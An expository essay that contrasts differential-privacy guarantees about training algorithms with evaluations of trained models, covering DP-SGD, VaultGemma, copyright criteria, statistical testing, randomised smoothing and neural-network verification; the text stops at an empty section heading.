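# Guarantees about training algorithms versus guarantees about trained models

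## What differential privacy promises and what the promise is about

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. An algorithm meets it if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues defined it for statistical databases in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train models on data that may contain private details. *VaultGemma* (2025), for example, describes a language model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network) trained entirely under DP. When it was released, the model was the largest trained with DP whose weights anyone could download.

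DP is a property of a training algorithm, the randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns a model, and not of the models it returns. Yet people mostly want to know about a particular system, such as whether it leaks a patient's record or is safe to deploy. Anyone seeking assurance about an AI system has to choose between claims about how developers trained and managed it and claims about the finished product. DP is the case in which researchers have worked out the first kind of claim in full mathematical detail.

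### From anonymous tables to private procedures

Hospitals and companies that wanted to share records used to delete names, addresses and dates of birth, then check whether the remaining table looked anonymous. One formal version of this check, k-anonymity, requires every row to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone.

People have been identified from data that looked anonymous. Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching an "anonymised" file against voter registration records. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified Netflix subscribers using the Internet Movie Database. Dwork and Roth (2013) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that three film titles and approximate viewing dates can be enough to identify one person. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Dwork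 and Roth imagine asking a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each answer is about many people, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait.

Dwork argues in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that privacy failed in the well-known cases because the goals were too weak, not because anyone had misapplied a sound definition. The goals ignored what an attacker knew from other sources. What a table reveals depends on what else its reader knows, so inspecting the table alone cannot show that it is safe. Researchers therefore defined privacy as a property of the process that produces the output, rather than of the output itself. This let them limit what any reader learns from one person's participation, regardless of what that reader already knows.

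The strictest rule for such a process would be that adding or removing one record never changes the output. In 1977, Tore Dalenius set a similar goal, that a release should not let anyone learn more about an individual than they could have learned without it. Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, explains why the no-change rule is useless. Any database can be turned into any other by adding and removing records one at a time, so a process that follows the rule must give the same output for every database, and that output contains nothing about the data. Dwork and her co-authors chose a weaker rule that lets the output change within a limit.

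Differential privacy limits only the harm that a person's own participation adds. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurer raises her premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. She would have been just as badly off had she stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not protect her from this kind of harm.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D' and every set S of possible outputs,

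Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^epsilon · Pr[M(D') in S] + delta.

M takes a dataset and returns an output, which may be a count, a table or the weights of a neural network. S is any collection of possible outputs, for instance all the models that correctly complete a sentence about Jane Smith's diagnosis. Pr[M(D) in S] is the probability that M returns an output in S when it runs on D. The inequality must also hold with D and D' swapped, so it limits both increases and decreases in the probability.

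Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Dwork and colleagues now define them as two datasets where one contains everything in the other plus one more person's data. In their 2006 definition, the datasets had the same size and differed in one entry. Changing an entry is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with an epsilon of 1 under the add-or-remove definition is guaranteed an epsilon of at most 2 under the 2006 definition.

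An epsilon also means little until one knows what counts as a record. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which brought DP to the training of deep neural networks, counted one image with its label as a record. A person who contributed k such images gets a weaker promise. When delta is zero, a basic theorem gives a bound of k times epsilon for a group of k records (Ligett, 2016, *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*).

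The probability comes only from the random choices that M makes as it runs, which Dwork and her co-authors call "the coin flips of M". The data are fixed in this definition. The guarantee holds even if D and D' are the worst possible pair and the attacker knows every record except one.

Epsilon sets how much the probabilities may change. At epsilon = 0 they may not change at all; at 0.1 they may grow by a factor of about 1.1, at 1 by 2.7 and at 5 by 148. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows why the definition limits the ratio of the probabilities, and why limiting their difference would not be enough. Suppose an algorithm publishes one randomly chosen person's record half of the time. In a dataset of n people, swapping any one person's record changes the probabilities by at most 1/(2n), so a limit on the difference would allow the algorithm when n is large, even though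 somebody loses all privacy half of the time. A limit on the ratio rules it out, because the probability that a person's record appears is zero if they are absent from the data and positive if they are present, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

Vadhan describes delta as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset, so researchers want delta far below 1/n. A positive delta is also why the definition covers sets of outputs and not just single ones. An algorithm could print the entire dataset next to a random whole number between 1 and 1/delta. Each possible printout would then have a probability of at most delta and would pass a test applied only to single outputs, even though every printout exposes everyone.

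### A survey with coin flips

The simplest differentially private algorithm is about four decades older than the definition. In 1965 Warner proposed randomised response, a way to survey people about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and reply "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is yes replies "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. Each reply therefore matches the truth with probability 3/4 and is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other. So e^epsilon = 3, which makes epsilon the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and delta is zero. To get a different epsilon, a surveyor changes the odds so that each reply is truthful with probability e^epsilon / (e^epsilon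 + 1).

The replies are still useful in aggregate. Desfontaines gives an example with 1,000 replies, 400 "yes" and 600 "no". About 500 came from the second coin and split evenly, so the surveyor subtracts 250 from each side. That leaves 150 "yes" among 500 honest replies, or 30 per cent.

Epsilon also limits how far a reply can shift an observer's suspicion, because the reply can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^epsilon. In Warner's survey, an observer who starts at 50 per cent can end no higher than 75 per cent. The protection weakens quickly as epsilon grows. At epsilon = 5, a suspicion of 10 per cent can rise to 94 per cent.

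A single completed questionnaire marked "yes" has no epsilon. The same answer could have come from Warner's procedure, from a respondent who always tells the truth (no finite epsilon), or from one who ignores the question and flips a coin (epsilon = 0). Dwork and Roth comment on the survey, in a passage Ligett reproduces, that "privacy is obtained by process" and that no response is good or bad in itself. A file of neural-network weights has no epsilon either, because epsilon compares the probabilities of an output under two datasets, and nobody can determine those probabilities from the output alone.

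A deterministic algorithm cannot satisfy DP unless it ignores its data. It returns one particular output on D with probability 1. If it returns a different output on a neighbouring dataset D', the first output has probability 0 on D', and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^epsilon · 0 + delta. That holds only when delta is 1, and any algorithm satisfies the definition then. The output must therefore be the same for all neighbouring datasets. Since single-record changes can turn any dataset into any other, it must be the same for all datasets. Computing the exact average of a million salaries thus fails the definition, however little the average reveals in practice.

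### What an attacker can achieve

The inequality has a second reading. Picture an attacker who sees the output and guesses whether a certain person's record was in the data, which researchers call membership inference. Let D contain the record and D' lack it, and let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker guesses "in". Then Pr[M(D) in S] is the attacker's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D') in S] is the false-positive rate. Substituting the names gives

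true-positive rate ≤ e^epsilon · false-positive rate + delta.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that this reading is equivalent to the definition. An algorithm is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private exactly when every guessing rule, on every neighbouring pair, satisfies two inequalities. The true-positive rate must be at most e^epsilon times the false-positive rate, plus delta, and the true-negative rate must be at most e^epsilon times the false-negative rate, plus delta. Later work, reviewed in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025), describes an algorithm by its whole curve of achievable error rates, an approach called f-differential privacy.

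With delta at zero and e^epsilon = 3, an attacker who wrongly guesses "in" for 1 per cent of non-members can correctly identify at most 3 per cent of members. Warner's survey reaches this threefold limit exactly, if one treats a true "yes" as the thing to detect. An attacker who takes every "yes" at face value has a false-positive rate of 25 per cent and a true-positive rate of 75 per cent. If epsilon rises to 5, the limit is much weaker. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the first inequality caps the true-positive rate at 148 per cent, which is no constraint, and the mirror-image inequality lowers the cap only to about 99.3 per cent. A guarantee at epsilon = 5 therefore allows for an attacker who is almost always right, though an actual attacker may do little better than chance, because the inequalities set only an upper limit.

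The ceiling holds however much computing power the attacker has. But the two rates are frequencies over many runs of M, each with fresh random choices, not the share of people an attacker identifies correctly from one model. This difference matters to anyone who tests a privacy claim by attacking a model.

### How to train a neural network with differential privacy

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures its error on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. Each example in a batch affects the step, and SGD does not limit the size of that effect.

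A developer could train as usual and add noise to the final parameters. Abadi and colleagues decided against it. In general nobody has a tight bound on how much the final parameters depend on the training data, and noise large enough for the worst case would wreck the model. They put the noise inside the training loop. Their method, DP-SGD, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
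2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch. If its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation sigma × C to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size, qN.
4. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average.
5. After T rounds, release the parameters and compute the total privacy cost.

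Clipping ensures that one example can move the sum in any round by at most C, a bound that is missing for the final parameters. The noise is proportional to C, so with sigma = 4, its standard deviation in each coordinate is four times the most that a single example can move the sum. The noisy sum can still reflect a direction that many examples in a large batch share. DP-SGD needs a delta above zero because the noise is Gaussian. Vadhan notes that the ratio of probabilities grows without limit far out in the tails, so no finite epsilon covers every output.

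Abadi and colleagues assume a strong attacker who fully knows the training method, has access to the model's parameters and may control all the other training records.

Each round uses the data again and adds to the privacy loss, and the last step tracks the total. For batches of 1 per cent of the data, sigma = 4, delta = 0.00001 and 10,000 rounds, the best general theorem available in 2016 gave an epsilon of about 9.34. The team's own method, the moments accountant, follows the shape of the Gaussian noise more closely and gave about 1.26. Both figures are valid for the same algorithm because a reported epsilon is a proven upper limit. Here a better proof lowered that limit by a factor of about seven without changing the training or the resulting models.

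The calculation uses only q, sigma, T and delta, not the training examples or the finished weights, so a developer can work out epsilon before training starts. The result holds only if the developer then runs the algorithm that the proof describes, and implementations can differ from it in small ways. For example, the 2016 analysis assumes that each batch is an independent random sample, but the same paper reports that efficient code shuffles the data and cuts it into groups of fixed size.

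### Algorithm, run and model

A training algorithm, together with its settings, determines the probability of each model it could return from a given dataset. A training run is one execution of the algorithm, with one draw of its random choices. A trained model is the set of weights that a single run produces, and it becomes the deployed model once people use it. For DP-SGD, the algorithm is the loop with its values of q, C, sigma and T, while the run determines which examples entered each batch and what noise was added to each gradient. Epsilon is a property of the algorithm because, once the random draws of a run are fixed, the same data always produce the same weights, and a procedure without randomness has no useful epsilon.

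"A differentially private model" is shorthand for a model produced by a differentially private algorithm. *VaultGemma* uses similar shorthand when it states that a model trained with DP provably bounds the leakage of individual data points. The shorthand can hide which data the algorithm handled. Many developers apply DP only to fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. *VaultGemma* points out that the model may by then have memorised personal information from its first round, and that private fine-tuning does not erase it. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, although the earlier data went into the same weights.

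DP is an ex ante guarantee, meaning that it is fixed before training and covers all the models the run might produce. An ex post guarantee depends on the output that occurred. For example, an algorithm that prints the whole dataset with a chance of one in a million, and otherwise prints a blank page, satisfies DP with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.000001. If it runs once and prints the dataset, everyone's records are public, but the ex ante guarantee remains true because it concerned the chances before the run. An ex post guarantee for the same run would have to reflect the disclosure. DP-SGD has milder versions of this problem, because some draws of noise hide a person better than others. A person's privacy loss is the logarithm of how many times as likely the actual output is with their data as without it. This loss differs from one trained model to the next, while epsilon stays the same.

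## The case for guarantees about the training algorithm

An ex ante guarantee gives little information about any single run. The researchers who developed differential privacy accepted that in exchange for theorems about what happens after the run, regardless of who reads the output or what else those readers have seen. Dwork and Roth present differential privacy as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that being included in an analysis will hardly affect them, no matter what other information exists. The case for ex ante guarantees rests on a few short proofs and on comparisons with privacy and copyright criteria that apply to a finished product.

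### Any attacker, with any side knowledge

An algorithm runs on the real data in one hypothetical world, and on the same data with Alice's record replaced by a default value in another. An attacker with some prior beliefs sees the same output in both worlds and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. Smith and Ullman (2021) state in *Lecture 5* of their university course on privacy that if the algorithm is epsilon-DP (with delta at zero), the probability the attacker then assigns to any statement about the data differs between the two worlds by a factor of at most e^(2·epsilon), or 1.22 at epsilon = 0.1.

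The 2 comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of the output under one dataset by its average probability over all the datasets the attacker considers possible. Replacing Alice's record changes the numerator and the denominator by a factor of at most e^epsilon each. The argument holds whatever the attacker believed at the start, even if the attacker knows Alice's relatives or knows that her illness runs in families. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) extends the result to positive delta.

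This saves the data holder some guesswork. Under k-anonymity, someone has to decide which attributes an outsider could look up, and a wrong guess exposes people. Desfontaines argues in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* that DP removes the need to assess the attacker's goals and abilities. Dwork and Roth point out that if Netflix had released its data through a DP algorithm, the Internet Movie Database would have been no more useful against a subscriber in the data than against one outside it.

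### Whatever people do with the output

Suppose M is (epsilon, delta)-DP, and a procedure f, which may be randomized, takes M's output but makes no further use of the private data D. Then f(M(D)) is also (epsilon, delta)-DP. This property is called post-processing immunity. Smith and Ullman prove it for delta = 0, and the same steps work for any delta.

Take a deterministic f first. Let T be any set of final results, and let S be the set of outputs of M that f turns into a member of T. Then f(M(D)) falls in T exactly when M(D) falls in S, so

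Pr[f(M(D)) in T] = Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^epsilon · Pr[M(D') in S] + delta = e^epsilon · Pr[f(M(D')) in T] + delta.

If f is randomised, let r stand for its random choices, which are independent of M's. For any fixed r, f is deterministic and the inequality holds. Averaging both sides over r gives the inequality for the randomised f.

For a trained model, f can be compression of the weights, further training on other data, or a conversation of a million prompts. It can also be an attack that nobody has invented yet, so the developer does not have to foresee every attack. The proof for DP-SGD uses the same property. It bounds the privacy loss as if the developer published every noisy gradient, and releasing only the final weights is then post-processing. Guarantees under some ex post definitions can fail after post-processing. Because f must not use the private data again, a developer who trains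 ten private models and keeps the one that scores best on those data has to count that selection toward the privacy loss too.

### Two tables that are each anonymous

k-anonymity is a property of a released table. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, show what can go wrong when two organisations each publish a table that has it. Two hypothetical hospitals in one city release their discharge records, one table 4-anonymous and the other 6-anonymous. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. These are the conditions listed for the patients who match her:

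| Hospital 1 (zip code 130xx, under 30) | Hospital 2 (zip code 130xx, under 35) |
|---|---|
| AIDS | AIDS |
| Heart disease | Tuberculosis |
| Viral infection | Tuberculosis |
| Viral infection | Flu |
| | Cancer |
| | Cancer |

Only AIDS appears in both columns, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis. Each table hides her among at least three other patients, as its k requires, and neither hospital could have found the problem by studying its own table more closely.

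Ganta and colleagues ran this intersection attack on two census databases and found that it also worked against l-diversity and t-closeness, two refinements of k-anonymity that restrict the mix of sensitive values within a group. They rightly note that the designers of these schemes never meant them for independent releases, but an organisation seldom knows what others will publish about the same people.

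### Adding up releases and people

If both hospitals instead use DP algorithms, with epsilons of epsilon1 and epsilon2 and independent random choices, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. Removing Alice changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^epsilon1 and the second by a factor of at most e^epsilon2, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(epsilon1 + epsilon2). Two releases at epsilon = 0.5 are therefore jointly DP with epsilon = 1. This property, called composition, still holds if the second analyst chooses an algorithm after seeing the first output, and deltas add up in the same way.

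Hospital 1's guarantee also holds if Hospital 2 keeps publishing k-anonymous tables. Hospital 2's table may still harm Alice, but Hospital 1's release adds no more to her risk than its epsilon allows. Each organisation can therefore design its release without knowing about the others.

Each person's total privacy loss does grow, and nobody tracks it across every company that holds their data. Dwork and Roth answer that some such loss is unavoidable. Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any technique, a result they call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Differential privacy lets a data holder track the loss as it accumulates.

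A similar chain of steps covers groups, because k people can be removed from a dataset one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^epsilon, so k removals change it by a factor of at most e^(k·epsilon). If delta is positive, the additive slack grows faster than k, because each later step multiplies the slack from the earlier ones by e^epsilon. The total slack is delta · (1 + e^epsilon + … + e^((k−1)·epsilon)).

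Group privacy also shows how small epsilon can be before the output stops being useful. The whole dataset is a group of n people, so if epsilon is far below 1/n, the output distribution is nearly the same for every dataset, and the output contains almost no information about the data.

The case for DP depends on the particular bound it sets, as well as on that bound applying to the procedure. Smith and Ullman note that a limit on the difference between the probabilities, instead of their ratio, also composes and survives post-processing but fails to protect people.

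### A criterion for the model: near access-freeness

Copyright offers a comparison in which researchers tried the other choice. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a generative model reproduces a protected work from its training data. They compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to the work C. In the strictest version of their definition, p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

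p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The safe model would produce something close to C only by chance, so p should rarely do so either. The formula resembles DP, but its probabilities are over the outputs of one trained model, whereas DP's are over the models that training could produce. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) therefore describes the criterion as a relaxation of DP. Vyas and colleagues note that a model whose weights encode its whole training set would completely violate DP but might still be acceptable under copyright law if it never outputs the protected works.

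This weaker requirement is easier to meet. One method does so without adding noise to training. It splits the data so that each protected work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. If each model reproduces its own memorised text half of the time and the two otherwise agree, the combined model never reproduces either text.

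Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, objects that the criterion limits only one answer at a time. He constructs a model for which the safe model flips fair coins. When a user's prompt is a position in the training data, Cohen's model returns the next k bits from that position. Fair coins produce those bits with probability 2^(−k), so the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 2^k, which is exactly the limit. The user can collect the entire training set by asking for one position after another. This also works when k is below 1. At k = 0.1, the model can return the correct value of a bit 53.6 per cent of the time, and repeating the prompt about a thousand times then reveals the bit with 99 per cent confidence.

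Cohen's summary is that the guarantee does not compose. More exactly, the bounds multiply as they do in DP, so the factor after m prompts is 2^(km), and Cohen's model shows that a leak can proceed at this rate. Under near access-freeness, every prompt weakens the guarantee, and users can send as many as they like. Prompting a finished model does not weaken a DP guarantee, because only access to the data does that and prompting is post-processing.

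Cohen built his model to leak, and he grants that near access-freeness may protect works in many natural settings. He also reviews an attack on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. When they used an image's original caption as the prompt, their chance of generating an infringing copy rose from 0.40 per cent on one attempt to 13.64 per cent over repeated attempts. They tested a variant of the original protection method, so their result is good but incomplete evidence that the weakness matters for ordinary models.

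The replacement that Cohen proposes attaches to the training algorithm. Consider a user who would produce a copy with probability at most beta when working with a model trained without the work in question. A "clean" algorithm ensures that the same user, working with the real model, copies anything with probability at most kappa. Cohen proves that DP training achieves this with

kappa = (e^epsilon · N + 1) · beta + N · delta,

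where N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draw on. The theorem needs a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any given protected work, because DP limits the influence of single items. The factor N makes the bound weak. With epsilon = 5, a negligible delta and 200,000 works, a user who tolerates a 10 per cent risk needs a beta of about 3 in a billion, near the lower end of what Cohen thinks a careful person can achieve. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model hopeless.

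### VaultGemma

Pretraining, the first and largest round of a language model's training, is the stage at which a DP guarantee is hardest to achieve in practice. Google's *VaultGemma*, a model with 1 billion parameters, drew its training data from the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as Gemma 2. Its guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sequences absent from the training data can therefore correctly identify at most 7.4 per cent of those present.

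The noise in each training step was modest, with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping threshold. Epsilon was low largely because the dataset was so large. Thirteen trillion tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences, and each batch contained about 518,000 of them, so each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch.

The same arithmetic gives a delta slightly above 1/n, although the usual advice is to keep it far below 1/n. An algorithm that published one randomly chosen training sequence would also satisfy a guarantee with these numbers. DP-SGD does not do this, but a reader has to know how the algorithm works to see that, because epsilon and delta alone do not rule it out.

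Google also tested the finished model for memorisation. The team took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of the text changed. They detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model in the comparison, but none in VaultGemma. The team tried only one way of extracting text, while the theorem covers all of them. But the theorem allows some leakage, and the test suggests that little occurs in practice.

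The private model is much less capable than its non-private counterpart, as these scores show (percentages, higher is better):

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested for factual errors by having models write encyclopaedia articles from a title and measuring what share of the claims the real article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent, Gemma 3 scored 50.4, and a Gemma 2 model trained on VaultGemma's data mixture scored 50.3. GPT-2, whose training data predate the articles,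 scored 39.1. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DP, since Gemma 3 had different training data and the Gemma 2 model has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma.

Ramesh and colleagues found similar evidence in a controlled experiment. They trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, repeating some more often than others. At epsilon = 30, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and at epsilon = 13 or below it learned none. DP is supposed to stop a model from learning what a single record contains. Here it also kept the model from learning facts that as many as 60 records shared, though a larger dataset would have reduced the effect of the noise DP adds.

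VaultGemma still seems to be the largest released language model pretrained with DP. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha used it as the example of DP at production scale, and Ramesh and colleagues chose it for their study of private pretraining.

### What the stated unit leaves out

DP protects only the unit and the dataset named in the guarantee, so private fine-tuning, the subject of Sinha's talk, does not protect people whose details were in the pretraining data. VaultGemma avoids most of this problem by applying DP from the start of pretraining, but its tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, came from earlier non-private models.

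The unit of protection is a bigger difficulty. Dwork and Roth's guarantee protects a person, while VaultGemma's protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model trained without that sequence. The model can still reveal facts found in many sequences. Some documents entered the mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a text that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 0.00002. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, that bound offers almost no protection.

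Defenders of DP can reply that this calculation is possible only because the guarantee specifies a unit. Readers can see what the guarantee omits and work out how quickly protection fades, which they couldn't do with a general claim that a model is private. Where records belong to identifiable users, a developer can also make the user the unit, as Google recommends. That option isn't available for web text, where a nurse, a relative and a local newspaper may all have written about the same patient. Grouping the text by author would still spread information about that patient over three units.

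## The case for judging the finished model

People who want safety claims to apply to the finished model start from the fact that only one of the models the algorithm could have returned is deployed to read scans or drive a car. If that model reproduces a patient's medical record from its training data, it doesn't help the patient that nearly every other run of the same algorithm would have kept the record private.

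A sound procedure can also produce a bad model. If a developer correctly runs DP-SGD on a dataset full of dangerous medical advice, the model will give dangerous medical advice, even though its privacy guarantee is valid. Releasing the exact average of a million salaries is unsound as a procedure, because it has no useful epsilon, but the output is harmless and exposes hardly anyone.

A guarantee about training covers only the harms its designers specified. The proof behind DP-SGD, for example, has no bearing on whether a model writes insecure code. Someone who tests the finished model can look for any failure they can recognise, including failures nobody considered during training. Their evidence can range from statistics to mathematical proof, and each kind establishes something different.

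### What a run of clean trials establishes

Suppose testers give a model n prompts, drawn independently from one source, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out every p that makes this probability smaller than 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. So if 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call an operation safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

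The rule uses only the trial results, so it works even for a model of unknown origin, but showing that failures are very rare takes many trials. A model that answers a million questions a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet the 0.1 per cent bound, and testers need three million trials without a failure to bound the rate at one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little too optimistic, because a car that failed exactly that often on average would complete such a drive about 37 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent limit is three failures per million miles.

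The bound also holds only for the distribution that the trials came from. Testers who sample ordinary customer questions learn how often the model fails on such questions, but an attacker searches for the one prompt that makes it fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Certifying one prediction

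A certificate covers every input in some region rather than only a sample of them. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The user makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma to every pixel value, and has the network classify each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network chose most often.

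An attacker who alters the image slightly moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and let r be the length of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. In its simplest form, the prediction stays the same as long as

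r < sigma · Φ^−1(p),

where Φ^−1 is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With sigma = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the certified radius is about 0.5. Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from the votes. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes.

Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an attacker could use the whole 0.5 to change one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input and change each by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

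*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Lécuyer and colleagues with popularising smoothing. They derived their certificates from differential privacy by treating the pixels of one image as the dataset. The randomness is added at prediction rather than during training, so the certificate applies to one particular network. Each image needs its own certificate, and a rotated photograph usually falls far outside the certified radius.

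### Proofs about a fixed network

Formal verification aims to prove that a network produces no unsafe output for any input in a given set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) formalizes this as the condition that, for every input x in a set X, the network's output lies outside a set S of unsafe outputs.

Most of the leading tools work by passing ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. If a neuron computes x1 − x2 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 1. If the final range contains no unsafe output, the tool has proved the property. The ranges are often too wide, for instance because x1 and x2 rise together. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take very long. Verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to be sound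 but incomplete, which means they should never certify a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

An annual competition measures how far the tools get. In 2025 it drew 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182. These are the best results by any tool on four of the sets:

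| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks (randomly generated) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |

The tools handled networks with tens of millions of parameters when the input was only two numbers, but when the inputs were images, they left some problems unsolved for networks with fewer than 4 million parameters.

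Sometimes only a check of the finished model shows how often training failed to produce the property it was aimed at. In one set of verification problems, two small networks classify sentences sent to chatbots, for example to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. Their developers had trained both networks to resist attacks within regions of the input space that contain rewordings of a sentence. Verifiers then checked 1,080 such regions and found a misclassified point in 662 of them.

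Developers can make networks easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained for this purpose labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. The winning tool could prove that 66.0 per cent would stay correct if every colour value moved by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that others can check.

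Language models are much harder to check because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with prompt length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that checking a model on every prompt up to a given length is infeasible even for modest lengths. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

Researchers have made progress by asking narrower questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. These results are not proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor of two, chosen to remove the false certificates seen in experiments. *BEAVER* (2025) reaches models of 4 to 70 billion parameters by bounding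 the probability that a model's output breaks a rule, such as one against leaking private data. It explores possible outputs piece by piece, and its upper and lower bounds are valid whenever the user stops. But output probabilities depend on the prompt, so a bound for one prompt may not hold for another.

### Evaluations by developers and governments

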